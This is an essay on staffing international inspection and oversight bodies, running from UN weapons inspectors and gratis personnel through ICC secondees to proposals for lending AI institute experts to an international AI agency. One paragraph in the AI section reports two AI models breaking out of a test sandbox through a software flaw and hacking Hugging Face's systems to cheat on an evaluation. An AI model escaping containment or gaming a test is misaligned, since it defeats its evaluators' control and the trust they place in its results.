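The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants subject to Article 100, "drawn from the broadest possible geographical base". The UN plan for organizing the commission repeats these terms. The resolution also allowed the chairman to recruit from international arms control organizations and called for high-quality technical and cultural training. The cultural training was presumably meant to help inspectors avoid unnecessary conflict with the Iraqis.

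According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, its staff were UN employees, unlike UNSCOM's. UNMOVIC was funded through the oil-for-food programme, under which Iraq sold oil with UN supervision, so no government had to pay its own nationals. Under its chairman, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could expect none in return.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
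| Who employed the experts? | Mainly the governments that lent them | The UN |
| Who paid them? | Mainly the lenders | The UN, from Iraqi oil revenue |
| Where did they come from? | Mostly industrial countries with advanced weapons | As many regions as possible |
| Who received the intelligence? | The commission and, in some cases, the United States | The commission |

The one-way rule dealt with a problem that new contracts could not solve, but it gave governments less reason to share their best information, because they could expect nothing back. No employment contract could stop an inspector from talking to officials at home.

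### The cost in skill and speed

Governments could lend UNSCOM missile engineers they already employed, but UNMOVIC had to recruit its own. It advertised for people who had designed, built or tested missiles, and for biochemists and bacteriologists with experience in fields such as molecular genetics and biological safety, according to UNMOVIC's *Employment and Training opportunities*. Experience in making weapons is concentrated in a few countries, so it was hard to recruit for both skill and wide geographical representation. In 2000 RFE/RL carried an assurance that there was "no reduction in the level of expertise". That is hard to verify without comparing the qualifications of UNSCOM's and UNMOVIC's staff, and an organization under pressure to look both independent and competent would be expected to say so whether or not it was true.

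It is clearer that UNMOVIC started more slowly than UNSCOM. UNMOVIC's *Executive Chairman* gives Blix's first day as 1 March 2000, ten weeks after the resolution. By the same stage in 1991, UNSCOM already had inspectors in Iraq. In November 2000 UNMOVIC was running only its second training course, in Paris, where Blix gave a lecture published in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* (Blix 2000).

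Although UNMOVIC had almost nobody trained to send in January 2000, this slow start did little harm because Iraq would not let inspectors in. The staff spent the time on recruitment, training and analysis, and in June 2001 they were still relying on material that UNSCOM had collected, according to RFE/RL. The new commission therefore began with knowledge that borrowed experts had built up. In 2002, as an American attack on Iraq became more likely, Blix looked for 80 more experts to add to the more than 200 people who had completed the training, The Independent reported.

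UNMOVIC kept many of its inspectors on a roster and called them up as needed. This saved money during the long wait to enter Iraq, but roster members presumably earned most of their income from other jobs, some of them with governments. The reform therefore meant that governments no longer paid inspectors during an assignment, but they kept some influence over the inspectors' careers.

### UNMOVIC in Iraq, 2002–2003

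Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 and ended when the UN withdrew its staff in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. After a panel of missile experts concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, inspectors supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons. The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles of these weapons.

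By that measure the new staff did their job well. But a less expert commission might also have found nothing, because there was nothing to find, so this is weaker evidence of skill than the discovery of the biological programme in 1995. The missile decision is better evidence, since it required technical judgement and went against Iraq. Intelligence was of little help. Blix said in June 2003 that when his inspectors visited sites suggested by foreign governments, they found something in only three cases, and never a weapon of mass destruction.

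The reform did less to build trust. Iraq readmitted inspectors because of the threat of war, not because of their new contracts. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused them of intelligence work, much as his government had accused UNSCOM. But no exposure of spying comparable to that of 1999 followed, so other governments had less reason to believe him.

UNMOVIC's independence did not make its findings persuasive in Washington. On 9 January 2003, the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said, "We know for a fact that there are weapons" (quoted in SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*). The US government trusted its own intelligence more than the reports of inspectors it no longer employed.

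After the invasion, UNMOVIC kept more than 300 experts on its roster and continued to train them. Diplomats increasingly saw its skills as worth preserving, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that argued for a permanent UN body of weapons experts. The Security Council instead closed UNMOVIC in 2007, and the UN lost the standing team it had built over seven years.

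## Uneven contributions: the UN's restriction of free staff and the ICC's later use of it

The inspectors on loan to UNSCOM made up a quarter of the UN's free staff in October 1996. Governments had lent a larger group, mostly military officers, to the UN's peacekeeping department in New York. The dispute over these officers was mainly about which countries they came from, and less about spying.

### How the peacekeeping department came to rely on loans

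Between 1948 and 1988 the UN mounted 13 peacekeeping operations. Over roughly the next decade it mounted 36 more, and at the peak in 1993 it had over 80,000 people in the field. In 1992 it created the Department of Peacekeeping Operations to plan these operations, arrange ships and aircraft, and take calls at night, but the UN had few people who knew how to run such complex missions.

In early 1993 the General Assembly encouraged the Secretary-General to invite governments to supply qualified people. *Is the UN Peacekeeping Role in Eclipse?* (McClure and Orlov, 1999) describes the result in the UN's peacekeeping department. McClure, who had worked in the department's planning service, and Orlov, who was posted to the US Mission to the UN, were both American officers, so they write from the viewpoint of a country that lent staff. When the department needed a transport specialist, for example,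 it asked governments for an officer with that skill. Within a couple of years, serving officers made up nearly a quarter of its staff of just over 400. Because these officers were free, the department could put off working out how many people it needed, and it had no approved staffing structure between 1993 and 1997.

On 31 October 1996 the UN had 442 type II gratis personnel, the highest total in the Secretary-General's counts of those years. Peacekeeping had 141 of them, UNSCOM 112, the war-crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda 87, and the humanitarian department 64. According to the United Nations, the Secretariat mostly accepted whomever governments nominated, without checking their background or qualifications itself.

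Few of the officers came from poor countries. Of the 111 serving in the peacekeeping department in June 1997, 69 came from NATO members and another 19 from Argentina, Australia and Brazil. McClure and Orlov attribute this largely to the cost of keeping an officer in New York. Donors had set up a trust fund to sponsor officers from developing countries, but by October 1996 it had paid for only four people.

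### The argument in the budget committee

The General Assembly's budget committee discussed the matter in March 1997. Tanzania's delegate spoke for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that then had 132 members. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997), he objected to the system of free staff, which he feared could be "the beginning of the end" for the UN as a truly international body. He said he did not doubt the officers' integrity or their governments' motives.

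According to his figures, one of the 63 free positions at the two tribunals had gone to a national of a Group of 77 country. In peacekeeping, the group's members supplied 32 of the 125 people, and only two of those 32 had contracts lasting more than two years. Yet developing countries had sent thousands of soldiers on the missions that these officers planned, and the UN owed them millions of dollars for doing so.

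He also complained that free staff sometimes ran units of the Secretariat and represented the Secretary-General in talks with member states, although they were not clearly accountable to him. Some had later obtained regular UN jobs, sometimes by bypassing normal recruitment procedures. A government that could afford to lend staff might therefore also get one of them into a permanent post.

Pakistan's delegate said that a handful of states had in effect taken over the work of some departments. By his count, 125 of the 143 military personnel in peacekeeping were on loan, including all 56 in the division for field administration and logistics. He wanted all free staff out of headquarters. Cuba's delegate accused certain governments of using loaned staff to infiltrate the Secretariat and obtain sensitive information, but gave no examples.

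The lenders' main defence was that the UN had asked for these people. The Dutch delegate, speaking for the European Union, cited several Assembly resolutions that encouraged such loans, and argued that the tribunals' prosecutors could not have achieved their results without seconded investigators and lawyers. The American delegate said that some of the expertise could come only from experienced officers still serving in their own armed forces. He feared that the UN would never have filled the posts in time through its regular procedures.

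Lenders and critics disagreed most sharply about money. The advisory committee on budgets had recommended that the UN include every position filled by free staff in its budget and pay for it. The United States objected that this would add many posts and might break the budget ceiling, which it would not accept. Tanzania's delegate had already called such objections unconvincing, because a UN able to budget for more than 70,000 troops could surely pay for some 443 people. The $12.5 million a year that governments paid their officers at headquarters was roughly 1 per cent of the $1.2 billion that he expected peacekeeping to cost in 1997. Member states could have paid that sum if they had agreed to. The shortage was real for managers, who could not raise the budget, but it was a much less convincing defence for governments that were holding the budget down.

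Some of those governments were also behind with their dues. The United States, one of the main lenders of officers, had failed to pay part of its 1995 assessment and had been in arrears ever since. Syria's delegate thought that states should pay what they owed before offering free staff.

The Secretary-General had also reported that when the Secretariat asked some lending governments to propose candidates for vacant, paid UN posts, they said they would rather lend people free of charge. Pakistan's delegate questioned their motives because of this. Armies may have wanted to keep their officers on the national payroll and get them back, but a government with that preference could not plausibly say that it lent people only because the UN had no money for them.

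Singapore's delegate took a middle position. He called the growth in free staff a symptom of the financial crisis and warned that restricting it would only leave important work undone. He wanted more developing countries to take part. The trust fund could have served this purpose if donors had put enough money into it. He saw no problem with free staff holding senior posts if they answered to the UN.

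Turkey's delegate defended the officers' impartiality by pointing to the more than one million soldiers who had served in peacekeeping while their governments paid them. As evidence that Turkey's four officers were accountable to the UN, he added that the UN's military adviser sent Turkey a yearly performance report on each of them. These reports could give the UN more influence over the officers if the Turkish army considered them in promotions, but they also gave Turkey information about how its officers were doing. The president of the UN staff unions, however, said that free staff would logically be loyal to whoever paid them.

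### Japan's position

Japan was rich enough to lend staff but largely sided with the critics. Its delegate, Mr Goda, told the committee on 17 March that people selected from an international pool of applicants should carry out the work member states had mandated. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1997), he was concerned that government nominees were working in many departments and occasionally making decisions. He would accept them only in exceptional cases, for a limited time, when the Secretariat lacked the expertise.

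Goda also questioned the advisory committee's plan to put all free positions in the budget. He asked why a government's nominee should fill a post that member states had approved, instead of a regular official chosen from applicants anywhere. He thought it unfair that all members should share the indirect costs of hosting people whom a few governments had chosen to send.

Japan's stance makes it harder to treat the dispute as simply one between rich and poor countries. Japan was not among the lenders on the Secretary-General's September 1998 list, so it had little to lose from a restriction. But it paid a large share of the UN's assessed budgets and would have to help pay for any replacements. A year later, Japan still supported ending the loans, provided this did not disrupt the peacekeeping department, according to a United Nations press release (1998).

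### Resolution 51/243

The Group of 77 introduced a draft resolution on 10 September 1997, the United Nations reported. Five days later the General Assembly adopted Resolution 51/243 without a vote. It established that free staff were no substitute for staff whom the UN should recruit to authorized posts. The Secretary-General could in future accept type II gratis personnel in only two situations:

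- After the Assembly has approved a budget, they may provide expertise that the UN lacks for very specialized functions, for a limited and specified period.
- When the UN receives a new or expanded mandate, they may give temporary and urgent help until the Assembly decides what resources the work needs.

The resolution also addressed loyalty by requiring free staff to meet the Charter's standards of independence, efficiency, competence and integrity, and to have the same obligations as regular staff. According to the United Nations summary, selection must be transparent and on as wide a geographical basis as possible, and the Secretariat must tell all member states when it needs someone. This ended the practice of asking a few friendly governments, but states that cannot afford an officer's salary in New York gain little from the change.

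The resolution's rule on budgets probably did more to limit donors' influence. It required the Secretary-General to include in a programme's budget all the staff it needed. The United Nations explained in 1998 that a specialist lent after the budget was approved would occupy one of those funded posts. Member states would therefore have agreed to the job before any government could offer someone to fill it.

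The Secretary-General also had to report every quarter on whom he had accepted, and every year on the nationality, length of service and functions of all free staff. These reports exposed weaknesses in the UN's records. According to the United Nations, its Nairobi office disclosed several previously unreported staff loans in November 1998. One was of a German scientific adviser on animals and ecology, who had started in October 1993. In the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*, a delegate complained, "We are given different figures at different times."

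### The phase-out

In December 1997 the Secretary-General proposed to end the loans that fell outside the new rules by 31 December 1999. His report, *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997), warned that immediately withdrawing large numbers of free staff would seriously damage the peacekeeping department. He expected no harm to four other offices, which had a total of 12 free staff, including five in procurement. This suggests that the work of these offices did not depend on free staff.

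The timetable soon changed when the head of peacekeeping, Bernard Miyet, told member states on 2 April 1998 that he would try to "get rid of them all by the end of this year". He planned to convert 106 positions into paid posts open to candidates from every country (United Nations, 1998). The American delegate warned against any rapid phase-out that would weaken the department.

McClure and Orlov interpret this as a bargain in which the department offered the developing countries an early end to the loans and hoped that they would support the money for replacements. They say it deliberately gave the lenders no advance notice. The developing countries welcomed the early date, but neither the advisory committee nor the budget committee was convinced that the department needed so many people, since far fewer peacekeepers were now in the field than in 1993.

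The United Nations' *Support account for peacekeeping operations* records that the Secretary-General asked for 469 temporary posts, up from 346, from the account that pays for most headquarters support to missions. The 106 conversions accounted for most of the increase. The United Nations noted that about 36 of these posts required officers in active military or police service. Governments would still have to release those officers, but the UN would pay them, so a poor country could now afford to put one forward.

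The United Nations reported that Canada's delegate asked for replacements to be in place before the officers left, so that their expertise would not be lost. The committee eventually set a deadline of 28 February 1999 for the officers to leave. By then, their numbers had already fallen considerably.

| Type II gratis personnel | October 1996 | November 1997 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping department | 141 | 130 | 100 |
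| War-crimes tribunals | 87 | 59 | 26 |
| Humanitarian office | 64 | 3 | 2 |
| UNSCOM | 112 | now type I | now type I |
| Other offices | 38 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 442 | 204 | 134 |

Some of the decline in the UN's published figures came from reclassification, so a department could appear to have given up its free staff when it had only changed their category. The UN moved UNSCOM's inspectors to type I, where it still counted 109 of them in September 1997. It also left 80 members of a disaster assessment team out of the November 1997 total.

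The UN also continued to accept new staff on loan, taking 23 people between July and September 1998. They included eight investigators for the Rwanda tribunal, seven of them Canadian, and six eminent political figures whom the Secretary-General sent to Algeria for a few weeks. Such missions fit the resolution's idea of a short, specialized task far better than years of routine work at headquarters.

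By September 1998 the peacekeeping department's remaining 100 officers came from 27 countries. The United States supplied 11, and Brazil, France and Italy supplied eight each. Only 17 came from members of the Group of 77, a smaller share than Tanzania's delegate had complained of in 1997. Withdrawing officers as their agreements expired reduced the number of free staff but did not make the remaining group more representative.

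### What peacekeeping lost

The list of the 100 officers' jobs supports both sides of the earlier argument. It includes engineers, medical advisers, mine-clearance experts and the head of the service that planned missions. It also includes nine officers who processed financial claims, two chief clerks and an administrative assistant. The UN could surely have recruited clerks without help from foreign armies. Forty-three of the officers had been there for more than two years, although their help was meant to be temporary.

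The department met the February deadline, and the United Nations reported that Miyet then saw restructuring it as his most pressing management problem. McClure and Orlov write that there was "little or no overlap" between the departing officers and their replacements. They expected the UN's ability to plan and run missions to suffer for many months, if not a year or more. They had an interest in showing that American officers would be missed, but Canada had foreseen the same danger, and the lack of overlap would have made handovers difficult.

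The department also shrank for a time. In September 1998 it had 394 people, including those on loan. McClure and Orlov give 343 authorized positions for 1999.

The number of peacekeepers rose again in 1999, when the UN took on large missions in Kosovo, East Timor, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2000 a UN panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, reviewed how the organization ran such operations. It found 32 military officers at headquarters supporting more than 27,000 troops in the field, and nine police officers supporting more than 8,000 police. The panel wrote that no national government would send so many troops abroad with so few officers at home.

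The shortage developed as headquarters support failed to keep pace with mission budgets. By the panel's costings, which include free officers at the price the UN would have paid for them, headquarters support fell from $52.8 million in the year to June 1998 to $41.0 million the following year, when the loans ended. It had recovered to $50.2 million by 2000–2001, but mission budgets had more than tripled in two years, from $813 million to an estimated $2.6 billion.

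The end of the loans was therefore only part of the problem. By mid-2000 the department had 404 staff of its own, slightly more than its combined total of paid and loaned staff in 1998. Its training unit had five military officers, the same number that governments had been lending it. Paid posts had made up much of the loss in numbers, but missions had grown much faster than headquarters, and the new staff had less experience of working at headquarters. The panel observed that staff capacity, once lost, "can take a long time to rebuild, as DPKO has painfully learned".

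Brahimi's panel recommended a substantial increase in resources, funded mostly from the regular budget. At the time, the department had to justify seven out of eight posts again every year, so its staff could not know whether their jobs would last. The officers on loan had probably faced the same uncertainty. Replacing free staff with paid staff makes an organization less dependent on those who lend it staff, but adds little stability if member states can cut the new posts every year.

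### The rule today

Resolution 51/243 still shapes UN practice. **Gratis Personnel Type II**, a guidance page for UN managers, allows such loans only in "extremely limited circumstances" and lists the same two situations as the 1997 resolution. But the rule covers only people who fall outside every other scheme, and governments can supply staff through several of those.

The restriction has been strictest for the type of loan that caused the dispute, and a government that wants to lend someone can still look for another category. Field missions, for example, use "government-provided personnel", civilian specialists with expertise the UN needs for its mandates, under the United Nations' *Non Uniformed Government Provided Personnel Guidelines* (2015). These specialists normally serve for no more than 24 months, according to *Consultants and Individual Contractors*. Some UN bodies may also take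 experts on non-reimbursable loans, a form of type I with a standard administrative fee of 14 per cent.

### From the UN tribunals to the International Criminal Court

The tribunals found it especially hard to give up borrowed staff. A lawyer who has spent two years on a case knows the witnesses and the documents, and a replacement must start again. When its number of detainees suddenly rose, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked to hire some of its free investigators and lawyers at once, without the usual six-month wait. The Secretary-General approved 17 exceptions, and 12 people had accepted jobs by November 1998. The exceptions kept knowledge in the tribunals but also gave former secondees the route into UN employment that the Group of 77 had objected to.

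In July 1998, while the UN was phasing out gratis personnel, governments adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 44 allows the court to use gratis personnel from member states, intergovernmental organizations and non-governmental organizations "in exceptional circumstances", under guidelines set by the member states. The prosecutor may accept offers of such personnel for his or her own office. Article 42 bars anyone in that office from seeking or acting on outside instructions.

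The court began using this provision on a large scale in 2022. On 2 March, six days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the prosecutor, Karim Khan, opened an investigation following requests from 39 member states. He then asked all member states for voluntary funding and for national experts on loan. By mid-May, 21 states had offered experts and 20 had promised money. That month the court sent a team of 42 investigators, forensic experts and support staff to Ukraine, including Dutch experts on loan. It was the court's largest field deployment until then.

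Human rights organizations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, warned that this generosity could create unequal justice. Some governments had resisted increases in the court's regular budget for years, then quickly found money and staff for the Ukraine investigation. Only months earlier, in September 2021, Khan had cited limited resources when he decided to focus his Afghanistan investigation on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, giving lower priority to alleged crimes by American forces and the former Afghan government. There had been no similar appeal for the Afghanistan investigation, and victims there could reasonably ask why.

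Khan replied that the contributions would speed up his office's work across all its investigations. Unearmarked money can pay for work on any case, and an expert who joins the Ukraine team may free a permanent investigator for another. But experts are harder to reassign than money, because a prosecutor who speaks Ukrainian or has handled evidence from that war is unlikely to be as useful in Sudan. Lenders can also favour an investigation without earmarking anything, by offering their best people when a case matters to them and no one when it does not.

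Many of the governments offering experts were also supporting Ukraine against Russia. This gives a defendant grounds to ask who selected the evidence, though it does not make the investigators biased. The ban on outside instructions does not fully resolve this concern, because an investigator's government may still control their next promotion. Judges offer some protection, since the prosecutor must persuade them before they issue a warrant or convict anyone.

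The court acted against an ally of the Western governments that supported it. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, at Khan's request. This is good evidence that donors did not control which cases he could bring, but it does not show whether his investigations had comparable staff. The reporting duty that the General Assembly imposed in 1997 would help answer that question if it also covered which investigation each secondee worked on.

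## Experts on loan from governments and national AI institutes

The International Criminal Court could borrow investigators because its member states' police forces employ many of them. But an international AI agency would need people who can assess what an advanced AI model can do, and only a handful of governments employ more than a few of them.

### The work and the skills it needs

No international agency for overseeing AI exists yet, and advocates disagree about what one should do. In May 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organization that would certify how well each country regulates its AI companies, leaving national regulators to oversee the companies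 themselves. Under these proposals, an agency would do some mix of setting standards, testing models and checking compliance.

Governments already lend officials who can negotiate standards. Testing AI models requires rarer skills, which the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists. The Commission is looking for people who can measure a model's abilities, attack it to find weaknesses, study its inner workings and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also wants specialists in dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. For compliance work, it wants auditors, lawyers, and paralegals to manage case files.

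Testers also have to contain the model they are testing. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An agency that ran such tests itself would need security engineers from its first day.

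### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the closest thing to a working international AI agency. The Commission set it up in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and it acts for 27 countries. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, require access to the models and evaluate them. It can fine companies that don't comply up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

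In mid-2026 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave these figures in a parliamentary answer, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She said that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so not all 40 are engineers, and engineers may also work elsewhere in the office. Stan puts the unit at 36 people, possibly because the two counts were made on different dates or differ in how they include temporary staff.

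A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together the two units had 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that they needed at least 200. The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in the two units in 2027 if the budget allows, which would bring them to a little over half of Voss's figure. A panel of 60 independent scientists will also advise on supervision.

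The office fell behind on its earlier hiring plans. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and meant to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By summer 2026 its staff had grown by only about 15. Between those dates, the office drew up a plan for 53 more people to handle new enforcement duties, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

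Senior technical posts were especially slow to fill. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. By the summer of 2026 it had gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. The office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many in it prefer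 to live in the United States, London or Paris.

Secondment would avoid some of these obstacles, because the lender pays the salary and the move to Brussels is temporary. But the lenders are short of the same specialists. When the Commission proposed moving more enforcement to the AI Office, it argued in part that member states were struggling to find experts for their own authorities.

### What the office asked governments for

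The office tried to borrow staff almost as soon as it was set up. In May 2024 Charalambous (2024), who headed the Commission unit in charge of selection, wrote to member states' ambassadors asking for 20 national experts: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists. The Commission would pay allowances for all the posts, which at 2026 rates would total between €1.3 million and €1.6 million a year.

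According to the notice for the policy specialists, they might help write guidelines and codes of practice, join teams investigating possible breaches of the AI Act, request documents from companies and take part in evaluations. An official whose government had courted an AI company could therefore be investigating that company or one of its rivals. The European Commission applied its general rules on loyalty and conflicts of interest to these posts, but those rules do not specify whether a government's stake in a case counts as a conflict.

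Later notices asked for rather different things.

| Notice | Posts | Main work | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, AI Office | 20 secondees | Carrying out and enforcing the AI Act | 1 year, extendable up to 4 |
| Autumn and December 2025, AI Office | 1 secondee | Encouraging the use of AI, managing projects and dealing with member states | 2 years |
| May 2026, the Commission's IT department | 1 secondee | Cybersecurity of the AI that the Commission itself uses | 2 years |
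| Summer 2026, AI Office | About 40 contract agents | Enforcing the AI Act, including testing models | 1 year, extendable up to 6 |

The conditions for secondees hardly changed from one notice to the next, because the Commission's general secondment rules governed them all. Secondees must have spent at least a year with the employer lending them. This is awkward in a field as young as AI, because an engineer who left a company for a ministry six months ago is not yet eligible.

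The European Commission first advertised the 2025 post, number 469249, with a deadline of 25 November and an expected start in the first quarter of 2026. On 12 December it advertised the post again with the same job description, a deadline in late February and a start in the second quarter. The Commission gave no reason in the second notice. The most likely explanation is that the first call produced nobody suitable, but the chosen candidate may also have withdrawn, or the employer may have refused to release them. The post was for someone who knew AI policy and public procurement, so its history is little evidence of how hard it is to borrow a model tester.

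In May 2026, the European Commission sought a secondee with a technical background and proven experience in machine learning and cybersecurity. But that person will work in the IT department and check the Commission's own projects. The notice appeared more than seven months before the earliest starting date, so borrowing an engineer this way may be no faster than hiring one.

The Commission does not seem to have published the number of secondees in the AI Office, or to have reported how many of the 20 posts it filled. If it filled them all and the experts were still there in mid-2026, they made up about 14 per cent of the staff, slightly more than the share of secondees in the Commission's taxation and financial services departments. Only six of the 20 would be technology specialists.

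For its main expansion, the office has turned to contract agents, whom the Commission employs and pays itself. They can come straight from a company or a university and stay for up to six years. The office had already recruited 27 technology specialists directly in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit has attracted people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI institute. The choice of contract agents suggests that the office does not expect member states to lend it enough people who can test models, though the Commission has not given that as its reason.

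### The British and American institutes

National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, employ the people an agency would most want to borrow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on the models.

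At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and another had moved from AISI to the AI Office. They changed employers rather than being seconded. AISI could not simply have lent someone for post 469249, because the Commission opened that call only to EU member states.

The United States and Britain planned to exchange staff. In April 2024 they agreed that their institutes would develop common ways of testing models, run at least one joint test and share information. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised "expert personnel exchanges". The summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) commits the institutes only to "explore" exchanges. It does not mention how many people would go, for how long, who would pay them or what they would be allowed to see.

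Neither government appears to have announced an exchange since. A few people may have gone without publicity, because a visit of a few months between two friendly agencies would be unlikely to make the news. The institutes did carry out the joint testing in late 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Testing the same model and comparing results gives two institutes much of what an exchange would, without either having to lend staff.

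### The network of institutes

The institutes in the international network also work together from home. Governments founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

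The network compares methods and runs joint exercises. In one exercise, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists six other participants, including Kenya and the EU, and says that Australia drew on researchers from its national science agency. This arrangement suits multilingual testing because an institute in Nairobi or Seoul can contribute knowledge of a language that the institute in London lacks. In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which gives guidance on choosing and running automated tests.

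An international agency could adopt these methods, and perhaps joint testing too. But the network cannot demand access to a model or order a company to fix it. Its members are also national bodies with national aims. NIST (2026), the American standards agency to which the US institute belongs, announced that the institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Most governments presumably want their own institutes to promote national interests too, but an evaluator on loan to an international agency would have to stop doing so.

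### A secretariat on loan and a panel of volunteers

Britain's national AI institute, AISI, already supplies staff for an international project by providing the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The British government commissioned what became the report after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. About 100 experts contributed to each of the two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, and some 30 countries have named representatives to an advisory panel.

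This arrangement is simpler than secondment because the secretariat's staff stay in their own institute, under its management, and nobody has to move or change contracts. The report's independence depends instead on the rule that its expert authors decide its content. A secretariat can still influence a long report through the papers it circulates and the drafts it tidies, but a hundred outside authors would notice if it tried to change a finding.

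The arrangement suits a literature review. The report draws largely on published research, so its secretariat does not need companies' secrets, and the secretariat does not decide whether developers have broken rules. An agency that handled such secrets or made such decisions could hardly rely on the employees of one government. The report also depends heavily on Britain, which could stop paying for the secretariat whenever its priorities changed.

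The UN chose a different model when the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members keep their own jobs, so the UN gets senior scientists without matching their salaries.

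The nationality limit prevents the kind of imbalance that caused the dispute over free military officers in the 1990s. It works for a panel of 40 because many countries have at least one or two good AI scientists, but it would be harder to apply to full-time model testers. The panel's support staff have to come mainly from existing UN resources, and the 1997 resolution leaves the Secretariat little room to borrow more staff.

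Neither approach is a guide to staffing an agency's laboratory. A scientist can review a chapter in the evenings, but someone who builds tests for a new AI model has to be in the laboratory every day, often at short notice, and needs access to the model and to computers powerful enough to run it.

### How developed the proposals are

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for lending institute staff to an international AI agency. The best-known proposals concentrate on the agency's powers and membership. OpenAI's leaders invoked the IAEA without discussing who would employ the inspectors. The closest official commitment is half a sentence on exchanges in the agreement between Britain and the United States, and it concerns two national institutes. The Commission's call of May 2024 is far more specific, with numbers, tasks and conditions, but it was addressed to governments in general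 and came from an EU body that already had a law, a budget and rules for secondees.

Certifying countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, would require fewer testers. One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It reviews each member with a team of officials from other members, who then return to their usual jobs. An AI agency could borrow institute staff in the same way to examine a national regulator. A government is more likely to spare a good engineer for several weeks than for two years.

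A plan for longer loans would have to settle questions that caused problems in older schemes: which files secondees may open, whether they may test companies from their home country, and what an institute may ask them when they return. It would also need to say who pays, because a country with a small institute may be able to lend an expert but unable to pay their salary during the loan.

### The case for borrowing from institutes, and the case against

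The best argument for institute staff is their experience testing models. Someone from AISI who has tested a model before its release knows which results are surprising, how a developer's engineers respond to awkward questions and how long each step takes. A new agency could spend its first year learning this. An institute also has no model to sell, so its employees do not stand to gain from a company's good or bad test results.

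The secondees' governments, however, may gain from the outcome of an evaluation. Several of the leading developers are American, so an evaluator from the US institute would often be testing a company that Washington wants to succeed, while evaluators from other countries would be testing a competitor of their own country's firms. The agency could keep secondees off cases that involve their own country's companies, but because developers are concentrated in so few places, this would exclude American secondees from much of the most important work.

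Few countries could lend experts. The network has nine national members plus the EU, and neither China nor India is among them. If the agency borrowed only from the network, a Chinese developer would have to give its model to people employed by the United States and its allies. The Chinese government would have good reason to refuse, and the history of the inspectors in Iraq would help it justify doing so.

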